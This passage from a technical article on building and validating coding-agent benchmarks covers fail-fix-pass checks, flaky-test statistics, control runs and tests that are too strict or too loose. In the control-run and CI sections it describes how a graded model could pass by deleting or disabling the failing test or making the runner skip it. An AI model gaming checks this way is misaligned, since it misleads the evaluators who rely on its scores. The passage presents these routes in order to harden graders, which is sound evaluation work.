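7. Keep the task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. If the task is a compilation error, keep it only if every run met steps 2 and 4.

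Step 2 is easy to skip. If the server that supplies Python packages is down during the first run and back up before the second, Splitbill fails to install, then passes with Mira's patch. The task looks valid even though the first run never reproduced the lost cent. Li and colleagues avoid this by replaying the failing job and requiring it to produce the compiler messages from the original log. After the patch, the job must compile without those messages.

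A pull-request benchmark usually has no original log to compare with, because nobody ran the new tests on the old code, but the builder can still look at how the tests fail. Guo and colleagues describe a task from attrs, a Python library, in which the test file imports a function called `to_bool` that only the reference patch defines. Before the patch the whole file fails to load, and after it all 21 tests pass. All 21 therefore look like fail-to-pass tests, even if some check code that already worked.

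SWE-bench's builders tried to discard such tasks, but *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) keeps them on purpose. Its program runs the tests on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the finished pull request. If the middle version doesn't build because it lacks something the pull request adds, the program treats the task as a feature request and counts every newly added test that passes at the end as fail-to-pass. This is a reasonable way to include new features, which most automated benchmarks lose, but the failure before the patch shows only that a name is missing. That is weaker evidence than a test that ran and got a wrong answer.

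Step 4 needs both of its conditions. A CI job can be set to continue after an error, so it may succeed with the error still in its log. An error can also disappear because the build no longer compiles the file that caused it. It's worth checking that the file was compiled, or that the failing test ran, since a test missing from the log shouldn't be counted as passed.

This validation depends on a program that reads the log correctly. For unusual log formats, *SWE-Bench++* has a language model write a new log reader. The system then deliberately breaks one of the project's checks and accepts the reader only if it reports the failure. Without these generated readers, the benchmark would lose about 16% of its tasks. Any benchmark builder could use the same test, even on log readers written by hand.

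Benchmarks also differ in how strict they are about the other tests. SWE-bench ignores tests that fail both times. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) requires every test in the test patch that failed before the fix to pass after it, and every test that passed before to keep passing. Under this rule, one unrelated broken test is enough to remove a task.

### What a valid task proves

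A task that passes this check has at least one solution in this environment, and its tests can distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired version of a benchmark of longer and harder tasks, sets a much stricter standard, under which the tests must accept every solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all others. Fail-fix-pass validation tries only one correct program and one incorrect program.

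Other correct repairs can therefore still fail. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 11 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro in which the developers' fix changed the version of a Go package. The researchers rebuilt a type of grader that has no internet access and holds only the packages the reference patch needs. The reference patch passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 AI-written repairs that the official grader had accepted failed in all three runs. All 6 passed once the grader also had the packages they required. In one task, three models had each added a version of a library that the developers hadn't used.

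The researchers chose these tasks because they expected problems, so 6 out of 15 is not a typical rate. Still, this grader would have passed a check that used only the reference patch.

Wrong repairs can also pass. GPT-5 produced 146 patches that compiled on ComBench, but people judged only 82 of them correct. Validation can't show whether the issue text or log given to the model is enough to solve the task, because neither run uses it.

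### How flaky tests get into a task

Suppose Splitbill has a test that passes with probability *p* whether or not Mira's fix is present. With one run before the patch and one after, the test looks fail-to-pass if it happens to fail and then pass, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. With *k* runs on each side, it must fail *k* times in a row and then pass *k* times in a row:

P(mislabeled as fail-to-pass) = (*p*(1 − *p*))ᵏ

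The same test is labeled pass-to-pass if it passes all 2*k* runs, which happens with probability *p*²ᵏ. The table lists both probabilities for three flaky tests.

| Chance that the test passes | Labeled fail-to-pass, 1 run each side | Labeled fail-to-pass, 3 runs each side | Labeled pass-to-pass, 1 run each side | Labeled pass-to-pass, 3 runs each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 25% | 1.6% |
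| 90% | 9% | 0.07% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 98% | 94% |

Three runs remove nearly all the false fail-to-pass labels. This matters because a typical SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test. If that test passes at random half the time, half of all correct repairs fail and half of all useless ones pass. But three runs rarely catch a test that fails once in a hundred runs, so it almost always ends up on the pass-to-pass list, where it can later make a correct repair fail.

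The formula assumes that the runs are independent. A test that compares two dates may fail only around midnight, so three runs at noon will agree without showing that the test is reliable. Spreading the runs over several days and machines helps. Alternating between the broken and repaired versions also helps, because a short outage is then less likely to affect only one of them.

Repeating a run is also different from retrying it until it passes. Ding and colleagues mention a company's training pipeline that retries failed runs of the reference patch up to ten times. Under this rule, a task whose reference patch passes only half the time would be accepted 99.9% of the time.

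### How flaky tests reject correct repairs

Grading is all or nothing, so small failure rates add up. If a task has *n* pass-to-pass tests and each fails by chance with probability *q*, the oracle rejects a perfect repair with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 500 tests each fail 0.1% of the time regardless of the repair, the oracle will reject 39% of correct repairs. With 51 tests, the typical number in SWE-bench, it will reject about 5%. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If all 500 tests failed together whenever one database was slow, and that happened 0.1% of the time, the oracle would reject only 0.1% of correct repairs.

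Requiring the reference patch to pass three times would filter out about 78% of the 500-test tasks, but it would also discard many good tasks from projects with large test suites. Removing the flaky tests and keeping the task is usually better, but rare failures are hard to find. A builder needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a test that fails 0.1% of the time.

It takes less compute to rerun a pass-to-pass test when it fails during grading. The chance that any of the 500 tests fails by luck twice in a row is 0.05%. Rerunning a flaky fail-to-pass test is harmful because it gives a wrong repair a second chance to pass. Reruns can also hide a real fault if the model's patch made the program fail intermittently. When a rerun changes the result, the grader can run that test 20 or 30 more times with the model's patch and with the reference patch, and compare how often each fails.

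### How unstable the SWE-bench family is

Ding and colleagues took 1,929 recorded evaluations of a self-improving coding agent on SWE-bench Verified and regraded each frozen patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only 2 of the 1,929 (0.1%) gave different results across the three four-processor runs, and both came from one task in Sphinx, a documentation tool. With a quarter of a processor, the majority result changed only for those same two.

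A further 23 evaluations (1.2%) gave a stable result that differed from the recorded one. Nine came from two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page that the researchers' containers couldn't reach. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The last seven came from a Django task and matched the recorded result on a second machine, but the researchers couldn't find the cause. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority result in 16 evaluations (0.8%).

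On these tasks, changes to the environment or the test list altered about ten times as many results as chance did. Rerunning the tests in one container reveals none of these changes. SWE-bench Verified is probably more stable than most such benchmarks because people screened its tasks. These evaluations also cover only three projects.

SWE-bench Pro did somewhat worse. Ding and colleagues ran the reference patch and an empty patch three times each on 120 tasks, without internet access. On 113 tasks, the reference patch always passed and the empty patch always failed. Of the other seven, four ran out of memory, two had reference patches that failed in every setup, and one needed to download packages. The researchers also regraded patches from AI models. Of the 292 accepted patches on valid tasks, 11 no longer passed reliably, while 9 of 112 patches that the official grader had rejected passed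 every time. The researchers didn't establish why those 9 passed, but a rejected patch that passes every run in a fresh container might well have been a correct repair.

In a follow-up on 63 more Go tasks, the reference patch for one task crashed in one of its three runs, and two patches from models failed with the same kind of crash. Ding and colleagues had committed beforehand to requiring that the reference patches pass every run, so this crash made the follow-up inconclusive. They recommend screening for unstable tasks before an experiment starts. Screening changes which tasks the result describes, so the number of excluded tasks belongs in the report.

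Many teams now leave out the tasks that fail in their own setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 484 of the 500 tasks as usable. Most of the other 16 need internet access or incompatible packages. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and went back to all 500. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training coding agents, leaves out 17 tasks. Nine have tests that use the internet, for example to post a file to a website, and two have reference patches that fail the tasks' own tests.

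Leaving out these tasks rarely changes a score much. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch excludes, compared with 59.9% on all 500. In theory, the difference could reach 3.2 points for a model that solved every task except those 16.

Homemade graders can be much worse. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), researchers checked their own grader for SWE-bench tasks by running the known-correct reference patches. These patches failed on 23 of the first 50 tasks sampled, on every run, for five different reasons. Without this check, the researchers would have blamed the models for all 23 failures. Anyone who adapts a benchmark should run all the reference patches first.

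### Why reruns miss flaky tests

A test that passes three times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 passes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

Studies outside AI benchmarks suggest that a few reruns can miss flaky results in practice. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) reports running the test suites of 2,162 commits repeatedly. Only 7 commits (0.3%) were flaky, but one of them failed in 5 of its 30 runs. At that failure rate, three runs would all pass 58% of the time. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* covers 52,610 builds that developers had rerun on identical code, about two thirds of which changed result. Developers tend to rerun builds they already distrust, so this rate does not apply to all builds. But 29% of the flaky builds needed more than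 one rerun before the result changed, and some needed 20.

*Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 Python tests that an earlier study had labeled flaky. On new hardware, only 62 (45%) both passed and failed at least once, even though some runs were on a deliberately stressed machine. Another 61 passed every run, with up to 100 runs each. Some of these probably fail only under conditions that the new machine never produced, and a benchmark builder relying on those runs would have listed them as reliable. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes up to 10,000 runs per test and still doesn't claim to have found every rare case.

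Running the tests three times without the fix and three times with it deals with the worst fail-to-pass errors. After that, results from real evaluations are better evidence than more runs. For example, if a pass-to-pass test fails on unrelated patches, the builder can remove it from the list.

### Control runs

The check that each task fails, then passes with the fix, often runs in its own script. Models' patches instead go through the grader, which applies the patch, restores the tests, parses the log and returns a verdict. Control runs test the grader itself by sending it patches whose correct verdict is already known.

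| Control | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | Accept | A broken environment, or a faulty test list |
| Empty patch | Reject | The grader treats a missing or incomplete result as success |
| Patch that deletes or disables the failing test | Reject | Models can pass by changing the oracle |
| Correct patch by someone who hasn't seen the tests or the fix | Accept | The oracle demands details that the task doesn't |

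Grading an empty patch repeats the first validation run, but it also tests whether the grader counts results correctly. If the test log stops early, a grader that counts failures may find none and accept the patch. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing got 38% of the airline tasks right in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, while a GPT-4o agent got 35%. Some of those tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed.

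A patch that deletes the test should fail in a pull-request benchmark if the grader restores the original tests before running them. The grader in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* undoes any changes to test files, whereas the older version only told the model not to make them. It's also worth trying a patch that leaves the test file unchanged but edits the project's settings so that the test runner skips it. A grader that requires each listed test to appear in the log as passed will reject this patch too.

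CI benchmarks have a harder problem. In CI-Repair-Bench, the oracle is the project's own workflow, and a model may edit any file. The grading steps that Muna and colleagues describe don't include restoring the tests, so deleting the 10.00 test would probably count as a repair. Always restoring the old tests would also be wrong, because some failures come from obsolete tests that ought to change. A builder could instead grade every repair with the tests as they stand after the developers' fix, including Mira's updated test, so that a model gains nothing by deleting it. But if the obsolete test was the only thing wrong, swapping in the updated one would fix the failure for the model, so such a task needs a different check or must be dropped.

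An independently written correct patch is the most informative control, but it takes the most work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers released a repaired task only after a person or model, working blind from the edited instruction, wrote an implementation that passed the hidden tests. A builder who can't do this for every task can do it for a random sample.

Ding and colleagues suggest instead replaying patches from other models that the benchmark has already accepted, which takes only computer time. This revealed the package problem described earlier. But those patches passed the existing tests, so replaying them can reveal a fault in a new environment but not a test that was too strict from the start. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) judges each task's tests against a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones. This is a much better check than using one correct and one incorrect program,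 provided somebody has sorted the patches without relying on the same tests.

The builder should repeat these checks whenever a test changes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) sets three conditions for loosening a test that demands too much. At least one test must still fail on the unrepaired code, the reference patch must pass every test, and the patches that solved the original task must still solve it. The researchers also reran the original tests on rejected patches, and they credited the looser test with making a patch pass only if the published failure happened again on their machines.

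### What validation throws away

Validation is usually the last of several steps that shrink a benchmark. ComBench's counts show where its tasks went.

| Stage | Bitcoin | OpenSSL | RocksDB | LLVM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of failed jobs | 585 | 3,938 | 2,240 | 5,004 | 11,767 |
| Compilation errors found | 121 | 162 | 265 | 4,412 | 4,960 |
| Errors with a matching patch | 76 | 27 | 146 | 168 | 417 |
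| After removing duplicates | 42 | 19 | 86 | 115 | 262 |
| Reproduced, and repaired by the patch | 12 | 19 | 64 | 105 | 200 |

The early drops are partly intended, since many failed jobs had no compilation error. The last step cut Bitcoin's share of the tasks from 16% to 6%.

Losing these tasks probably skews the results, because failures that depend on a particular library or operating system are hard to reproduce and often hard to repair too. Suppose half of the candidates are ordinary errors, of which the builder reproduces 90% and a model repairs 80%. The other half depend on the environment, and the builder reproduces 30% of these while the model would repair 40%. The model's success rate over all the candidates is 60%, but the benchmark contains three ordinary errors for each environmental one, so the model scores 70%.

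In general, if *w* is a type's share of the candidates, *r* the share of that type that the builder reproduces and *s* the model's success rate on it, then

benchmark score = Σ *w r s* / Σ *w r*

Giving each task a weight of 1/*r* corrects the distortion, as long as the reproduced tasks of each type are as hard as the lost ones. If each ComBench project is treated as a type, GPT-5's rate of compiling patches stays at 73%, and its rate of correct repairs falls from 41% to 39%. The change is small, but these weights correct only for the mix of projects. The 12 Bitcoin tasks that were reproduced may well be the easiest of the 42, and no weighting can correct for that.

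Other benchmarks lose more candidates. *SWE-Bench++* began with 137,048 pull requests. Of these, 28,513 got a working environment and a readable log, and 11,133 passed the later quality checks. The environment stage kept 41% of the Python candidates but only about 10% of those in C and C++. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 153,400 candidates and ended with 21,336 tasks. They found working installation steps for at least one task in only 31% of the projects.

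ComBench's last step rejected only 62 tasks, few enough for a builder to examine one by one, and they are worth examining. If the original error doesn't appear, the environment is at fault. If it appears and the trimmed patch fails, the builder can try the developer's full commit. If that works, the trimming removed something necessary, and the builder can restore it and keep the task. Failures that need a real GitHub machine could go into a separate group with its own score, which would keep some of the environmental problems that are lost in containers.

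## Descriptions and tests that reject correct repairs

Fail-fix-pass validation checks only one repair, the developer's, so it can't show whether the tests would accept other correct repairs. Many false rejections come from a mismatch between the description the model reads and the tests used to grade its repair.

### Tests written for one change

Mira wrote her test to confirm that her change worked. Her reviewer read the test with the change, and neither of them expected someone else to write a different repair from the issue text alone.

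Suppose she had put the rounding code in a new function, `share_cents`, which her test imports by name. A model that correctly repairs the bug inside the old function would fail because its code has no `share_cents`. The failed import would also stop the whole test file from loading, so the repair would appear to have broken everything the file tests. Or suppose her pull request also made the program refuse a bill with zero people, and she tested for the exact message "At least one person must pay". The user complained only about a lost cent, so a model couldn't infer from the complaint that it should add this check or how to word the message.

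The more tests a task has, the more chances there are that one requires something the description omits. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes 98 larger pieces of work from seven projects, with an average of 17.1 fail-to-pass tests each. If each test independently had a 2% chance of this problem, and failing one test failed the task, about 29% of tasks with 17 tests would be unfair, compared with 2% of tasks with one test.

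### What engineers found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published a second review of 138 of the 500, the ones that its 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any flaw that one of them flagged.

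Material flaws were found in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that a correct repair need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked functions missing from the description. A further 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so its audit shows that at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But a model could still score higher than 83.6%, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

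OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which the description never mentions. A model could add the missing information to the diagrams without creating a function of that name, and the test file would then stop with an import error before running any tests. Neither SWE-bench's original filter for missing names nor the 2024 screening removed this task.

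The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers, *a*, *n* and *p*, and looks for every *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it missed the root 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, 0 is a root because both *a* and 0⁵ leave remainder 0, but the function didn't return it.

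The pull request that fixed the missing root also closed two other issues, and its author noted that the function now supported composite moduli, values of *p*, such as 15, that are products of smaller numbers. The tests cover all three issues, but the task includes the text of only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### Detecting strict tests with language models

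Reviewing each of 138 tasks six times takes at least 828 reviews, more than most builders can manage. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* instead used two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as reviewers. Each model saw only the description and the tests. It was asked whether the tests would accept every correct repair that competent developers might write if they knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

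The models answered on a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the tests check what the description states, and 2 means they go beyond it only in ways a careful reader would infer. At 3, the tests require one valid choice among several, such as the exact wording of a message. At 4, they check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. The researchers flagged a task only if both models gave it at least 3.

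They checked this method on 206 tasks. It flagged 89% of the 112 tasks that people had found too strict and 4% of the 94 that people and successful models had shown to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% of the too-strict tasks but also flagged 18% of the fine ones, so adding the second model was worthwhile. The method probably does worse on borderline tasks, since these were clear cases.

Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions to the Verified leaderboard, most of them from 2025, solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Of the tasks that none of the 30 solved, 85% were flagged. As models improve, most of their remaining failures are therefore on tasks where the grade may be wrong.

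The table shows three flagged tasks, each with a sensible repair that the original tests reject. The first two come from Django's web form code.

| What the user wanted | What the test requires | A repair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A date field that doesn't crash when someone enters an enormous year | The field returns exactly "0-0-0" | Return the entered values, as the field already does for other invalid dates |
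| A username field whose web page again includes the maximum length | The program stores the length as the number 255 | Store the text "255", as Django's own text field does, which produces the same page |
| Pylint data in the standard place, `~/.local/share/pylint` | Pylint uses the standard cache folder instead | Use the folder that the user named |

To test the flags, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the description did not specify. They then regraded 2,186 patches, from the 30 submissions, that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else. Of these patches, 61% passed the loosened tests. In the pylint example, all 30 submissions had failed the original tests and all 30 passed the loosened ones.

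A looser test will also pass more wrong repairs, so the researchers ran a control. They forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed (120) then passed. Five tasks produced 96 of these passes. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong repairs of the same kind. Claude also helped flag the tasks whose tests it later loosened, so the two steps aren't independent.

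If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, which the researchers treat as an upper limit. Of the 30 submissions, 28 would change rank, one of them by ten places, but nine of the original top ten would stay in the top ten. The submissions start within 43 tasks of one another, so even small changes reorder them. Strict tests lower all of these systems' scores by similar amounts, so they are a bigger problem for measuring a model's capability than for choosing between very different models.

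### When the project's conventions fill the gap

Benchmarks don't have to state everything they test. Developers on a real project rarely get complete instructions, so they look at how neighboring functions report errors, for example, and do the same. If every description spelled out such details, a benchmark would no longer test this skill, which matters because a model that ignores a project's conventions writes worse code.

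There is some evidence that strong models can fill these gaps. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) covers 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests share newly introduced names with the reference patch. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, solved 38 of them without being given a list of those names. Some names may have been in the issue text, and the model may have remembered others from training. Even so, the paper's argument that a solver can't recover such names from the issue alone seems too strong. The researchers had a model rate how hard each name was to recover, from 0 (the issue states it) to 3 (the developer chose it freely), and the average was 1.88, just under the score for a name that convention constrains.

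Project conventions don't justify every strict test, though. In both Django examples in the table, the repair that follows the project's existing code fails, so a model that studied Django more carefully would have been more likely to get the wrong grade.

Auditors have several ways to decide whether a hidden test is fair. A useful principle from *Relic* (2026) is that a benchmark may hide test cases but not requirements. For example, if the description requires support for all valid JSON files, a hidden test can fairly use an unfamiliar JSON file. A test with a YAML file is unfair if the description lists JSON and CSV. Likewise, a requirement to record errors doesn't justify a test that accepts only one unpublished wording. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro counted an omission as a flaw only if a solver couldn't reasonably infer the missing requirement.

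For a benchmark with 4,404 descriptions, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) checked whether each description gave a competent engineer all the publicly relevant behavior needed to pass the tests, including function names, error types and edge cases, without saying how to build the solution. Three models reviewed each description, and all three had to approve the same text. Of the first 6,688 descriptions, 74.6% passed the initial review. One model rejected 21.5% and another only 10.6%, so with a single reviewer the results would have depended heavily on which model was used. Models then rewrote most of the rejected descriptions, which went through a new review.

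In the final benchmark, 575 descriptions are "hard but fair", meaning that no blind attempt solved the task but the reviewers still found the description adequate. This category separates difficulty from unfairness, so a builder can keep hard tasks that would be lost by deleting every unsolved one. But the researchers acknowledge that the reviewing models had seen the hidden tests, and knowing the answer can make a detail seem obvious.

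*TestJack* (2026) uses models' behavior as evidence instead. It treats a requirement as ambiguous if the description omits it and most models that passed the task's official tests ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE have incomplete descriptions. The rule takes little work to apply and doesn't rely on opinion, but it excuses any mistake that most models share. If models usually forget to handle empty lists, the rule would call that requirement ambiguous even if every other function in the project handles them.

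It seems best to have auditors list every detail the tests require and cite the line in the description or existing code that settles it. For any detail without such a line, they try to write a sensible repair that makes a different choice. If they can, the task lacks information, and if every sensible repair would make the same choice, the test is fair. The models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* followed almost this procedure, but they couldn't see the repository, so they had to guess which conventions existed.

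### Failures hidden behind the first one

CI benchmarks have a similar gap because the log often ends at the first failing step. Suppose Mira pushes a commit that contains both the rounding bug and a line that is too long. Splitbill's workflow stops at the formatting check, so the log shows only the long line. A model shortens it, and the workflow goes on to run the tests. The 10.00 test then fails because of the rounding bug, and the benchmark counts the repair as unsuccessful.

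This rejection is arguably correct, because Muna and colleagues define the task as making the whole workflow pass, which is also what developers want. But the model fixed every error it could read about. Mira would push the same one-line repair, read the second log and fix the one-cent error, whereas CI-Repair-Bench grades only one patch per task. In effect, the benchmark compares a model's first attempt with a result that may have taken the developers several attempts.

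A skilled agent could avoid part of this by reading the workflow file and running the later steps itself before submitting. The procedure Muna and colleagues tested has no such stage. Only 107 of the 455 GPT-5-mini patches that applied cleanly passed, and the failure rate for applied patches ranged from 73% to 89% across the four models. These failures include both patches that repaired nothing and patches that repaired the reported failure but then ran into another one. Muna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not credit partial repairs.

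Compilation errors can also hide one another. Many build tools stop soon after the first file that fails, so repairing that file may expose an error in the next. But a compilation check accepts more repairs than a developer's test does, because any code that compiles passes. Li and colleagues point out that one error message often has several plausible repairs. If `split.cpp` calls a function that no longer exists, a model can call the new function or restore the old one, without having to guess a name used in a hidden test.

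A builder can find most hidden failures before release. In GitHub Actions, a step normally runs only if the earlier ones succeeded, but a setting in the workflow file can make it run anyway. Running the failing commit once with this setting gives a more complete log. Some steps still can't run after an earlier failure. For example, tests can't run if the project won't install. In these cases, the builder can apply only the part of the reference patch that fixes the first failure, rerun the workflow and save the new log.

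The builder can then include all the logs in the task, or let the model submit several patches and read the new log after each. Multiple attempts are closer to how developers work, but they also give the model more chances to pass by luck, so the number of attempts should be fixed and published. The builder can also report separate rates for removing the reported failure and for making the whole workflow pass. A model that does well on the first and badly on the second may only need the new log to finish the repair.

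### Adding missing details to the description

The simplest fix for a strict test is to tell the model what the test requires. One extra line giving the name and location of `get_annotation` would make the Pylint task much fairer. But each such addition may also give away part of the solution.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* offers a rule for choosing what to add to a task description. A program compares the reference patch with the test patch and selects only new names that one defines and the other uses. The description then gives only each function's name, file and inputs. In an SWE-bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, this reveals that `locale.py` should contain a function `get_best_parsable_locale` with two inputs. A hint that a model wrote after seeing the reference patch would also reveal the command to run, the preferred languages and the error to raise, but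 it is 13 times as long.

The researchers tried several sets of names on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The table gives the share that each model solved.

| Names revealed | Names per task | GPT-5.6 Luna | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.8% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Only names shared by the code and the tests | 1.2 | 69.5% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| Widest selection | 17.2 | 72.5% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

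The strongest model got most of its gain from the short list. The two weaker models improved considerably more with the long one, possibly because 17 names outline the solution. Fuller hints helped even more. On the 68 tasks with shared names, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 7 with no hints, 20 with the names, files and inputs, and 49 once the hints also described each function's behavior. Some of those descriptions may have supplied requirements that the tests enforced, and others may have given away the solution, but we can't distinguish these effects from the solve rates alone.

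The researchers ran each setup only once, so small differences mean little. In two runs with no hints, DeepSeek solved 11 and then 14 of the 131 tasks. Revealing names didn't always help. On 26 tasks from another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 18 both with and without the short list.

A list of names also doesn't help when a test requires the value "0-0-0" or a particular message. SWE-bench Pro's descriptions already contain written requirements and function details, yet the two models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* still flagged 35% of its tasks after reading them.

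A benchmark builder can find the names that tests depend on without using a model, by renaming one new function throughout the reference patch and running the unchanged tests. Renaming doesn't change the program's behavior, so any test that now fails depends on the name. The description should include that name unless the existing code already does. To measure how much the name affects scores, the builder can give a model perhaps ten attempts with the full description and ten with only the name removed. If the number of successes falls from nine to two, the task mostly measures whether the model can guess or remember the name.

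### Tests that accept other correct repairs

The other option is to make the test check only what the user needs. Splitbill's test could check that there are three shares, that they add up to 10.00 and that no two differ by more than a cent. It would accept a repair that gives the spare cent to the last person and still reject the original 3.33, 3.33, 3.33. If the builder also runs these checks on 20.00, they catch the repair that always adds a single cent. One person can write such tests from the description while another writes the solution, so choices in the solution don't slip into the tests.

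Loosening an existing test takes more care. The new pylint test in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* accepts almost any complete path that contains "pylint", so it passes a correct repair but would also pass one that stores the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which the user never wanted. New tests can also be too strict. *TestJack* describes a DeepSWE task about a monitor that reports a service as recovered after two successes in a row. All seven audited solutions passed the official tests and correctly announced the recovery with a streak of 2. An extra test written to find hidden mistakes rejected all seven because of that number, but the auditors judged that the solutions had no defect.

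A single independent solution, like the one among the control runs, can easily miss a strict test. Suppose a fraction *f* of sensible repairs would fail. The chance that *k* independent ones all pass, leaving the fault undetected, is

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a task's tests would reject one sensible repair in five, trying a single solution misses the problem 80% of the time, trying five misses it 33% of the time, and trying ten misses it 11% of the time. The solutions should come from different people or quite different models, because systems with similar training tend to make the same choices. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* wrongly flagged four tasks. One required a fixed order for a list and another an exact error message, but nearly every leading submission passed them.

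Reading failed solutions can also reveal mismatches between a task's description and its tests. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the researchers first had a model look for mismatches by reading each task, then ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task and examined the failures. The second step flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed. In one, from a security scanner called vuls, the instruction was to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two of the four combinations did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepts only `Sample` because the developer's code also removes the `.app` ending. Adding a sentence to the instruction or changing the test to accept both names would fix the task.

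## Checks that accept wrong repairs

A single test can be both too strict and too loose. Mira's 10.00 test rejects some correct repairs but accepts the wrong repair that always hands out one extra cent.

### Code that never runs and behavior that nobody checks

Some wrong repairs pass because no test runs the faulty lines. Suppose a model fixes the lost cent but also adds a branch for refunds (negative bills) and misspells a variable there. Python raises an error for a misspelled name only when it runs that line. If no test splits a refund, the repair passes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real case from sympy, where an accepted patch refers to an error type that the code hadn't defined.

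SWE-bench can accept wrong repairs because it runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed. In one Django task, a tool had to make Django write session data in an older format. Its patch passed those test files but failed a test elsewhere in the project, apparently because Django's existing function couldn't read the data that the patched code wrote.

Other wrong repairs pass because the tests run the changed lines without checking the behavior that matters. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a statistical charting library. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue asks it to handle missing data. A patch from an IBM tool removes the missing values from each list separately, then stops with an error if the lists have different lengths. The patch passes the developer's test because both lists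 in that test have the same number of missing values.

The researchers added a test in which only *x* has missing values. Take *x* = 1, 2, missing, 4 and *y* = 1, 4, 9, 16. Three complete pairs remain, which is enough to fit a curve, but the patch drops missing values from each list separately, so it has three *x* values and four *y* values and stops. A case that neither test covers looks worse. If *x* lacks its third value and *y* lacks its first, both lists have three values left, so the patch would match 1 with 4 and 2 with 9 and draw the wrong curve without any error.

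### Strengthening the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had GPT-5 write stricter tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and include unusual inputs.
2. Loosen any new test that depends on how the reference patch does its work.
3. Find the nearby lines that affect the patch or depend on it, and write tests for those that no test runs yet.
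4. Write mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that are meant to contain a subtle fault and still pass the developer's tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
5. For each faulty mutant that still passes, add a test that it fails. If a mutant behaves like the reference patch but fails, loosen the test responsible.

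One mutant comes from astropy, an astronomy library that reads a data format in which "NO" marks a missing value. According to the issue, capitalization shouldn't matter. The mutant recognizes "NO" and "no" and passes the developer's tests, but it fails on "No".

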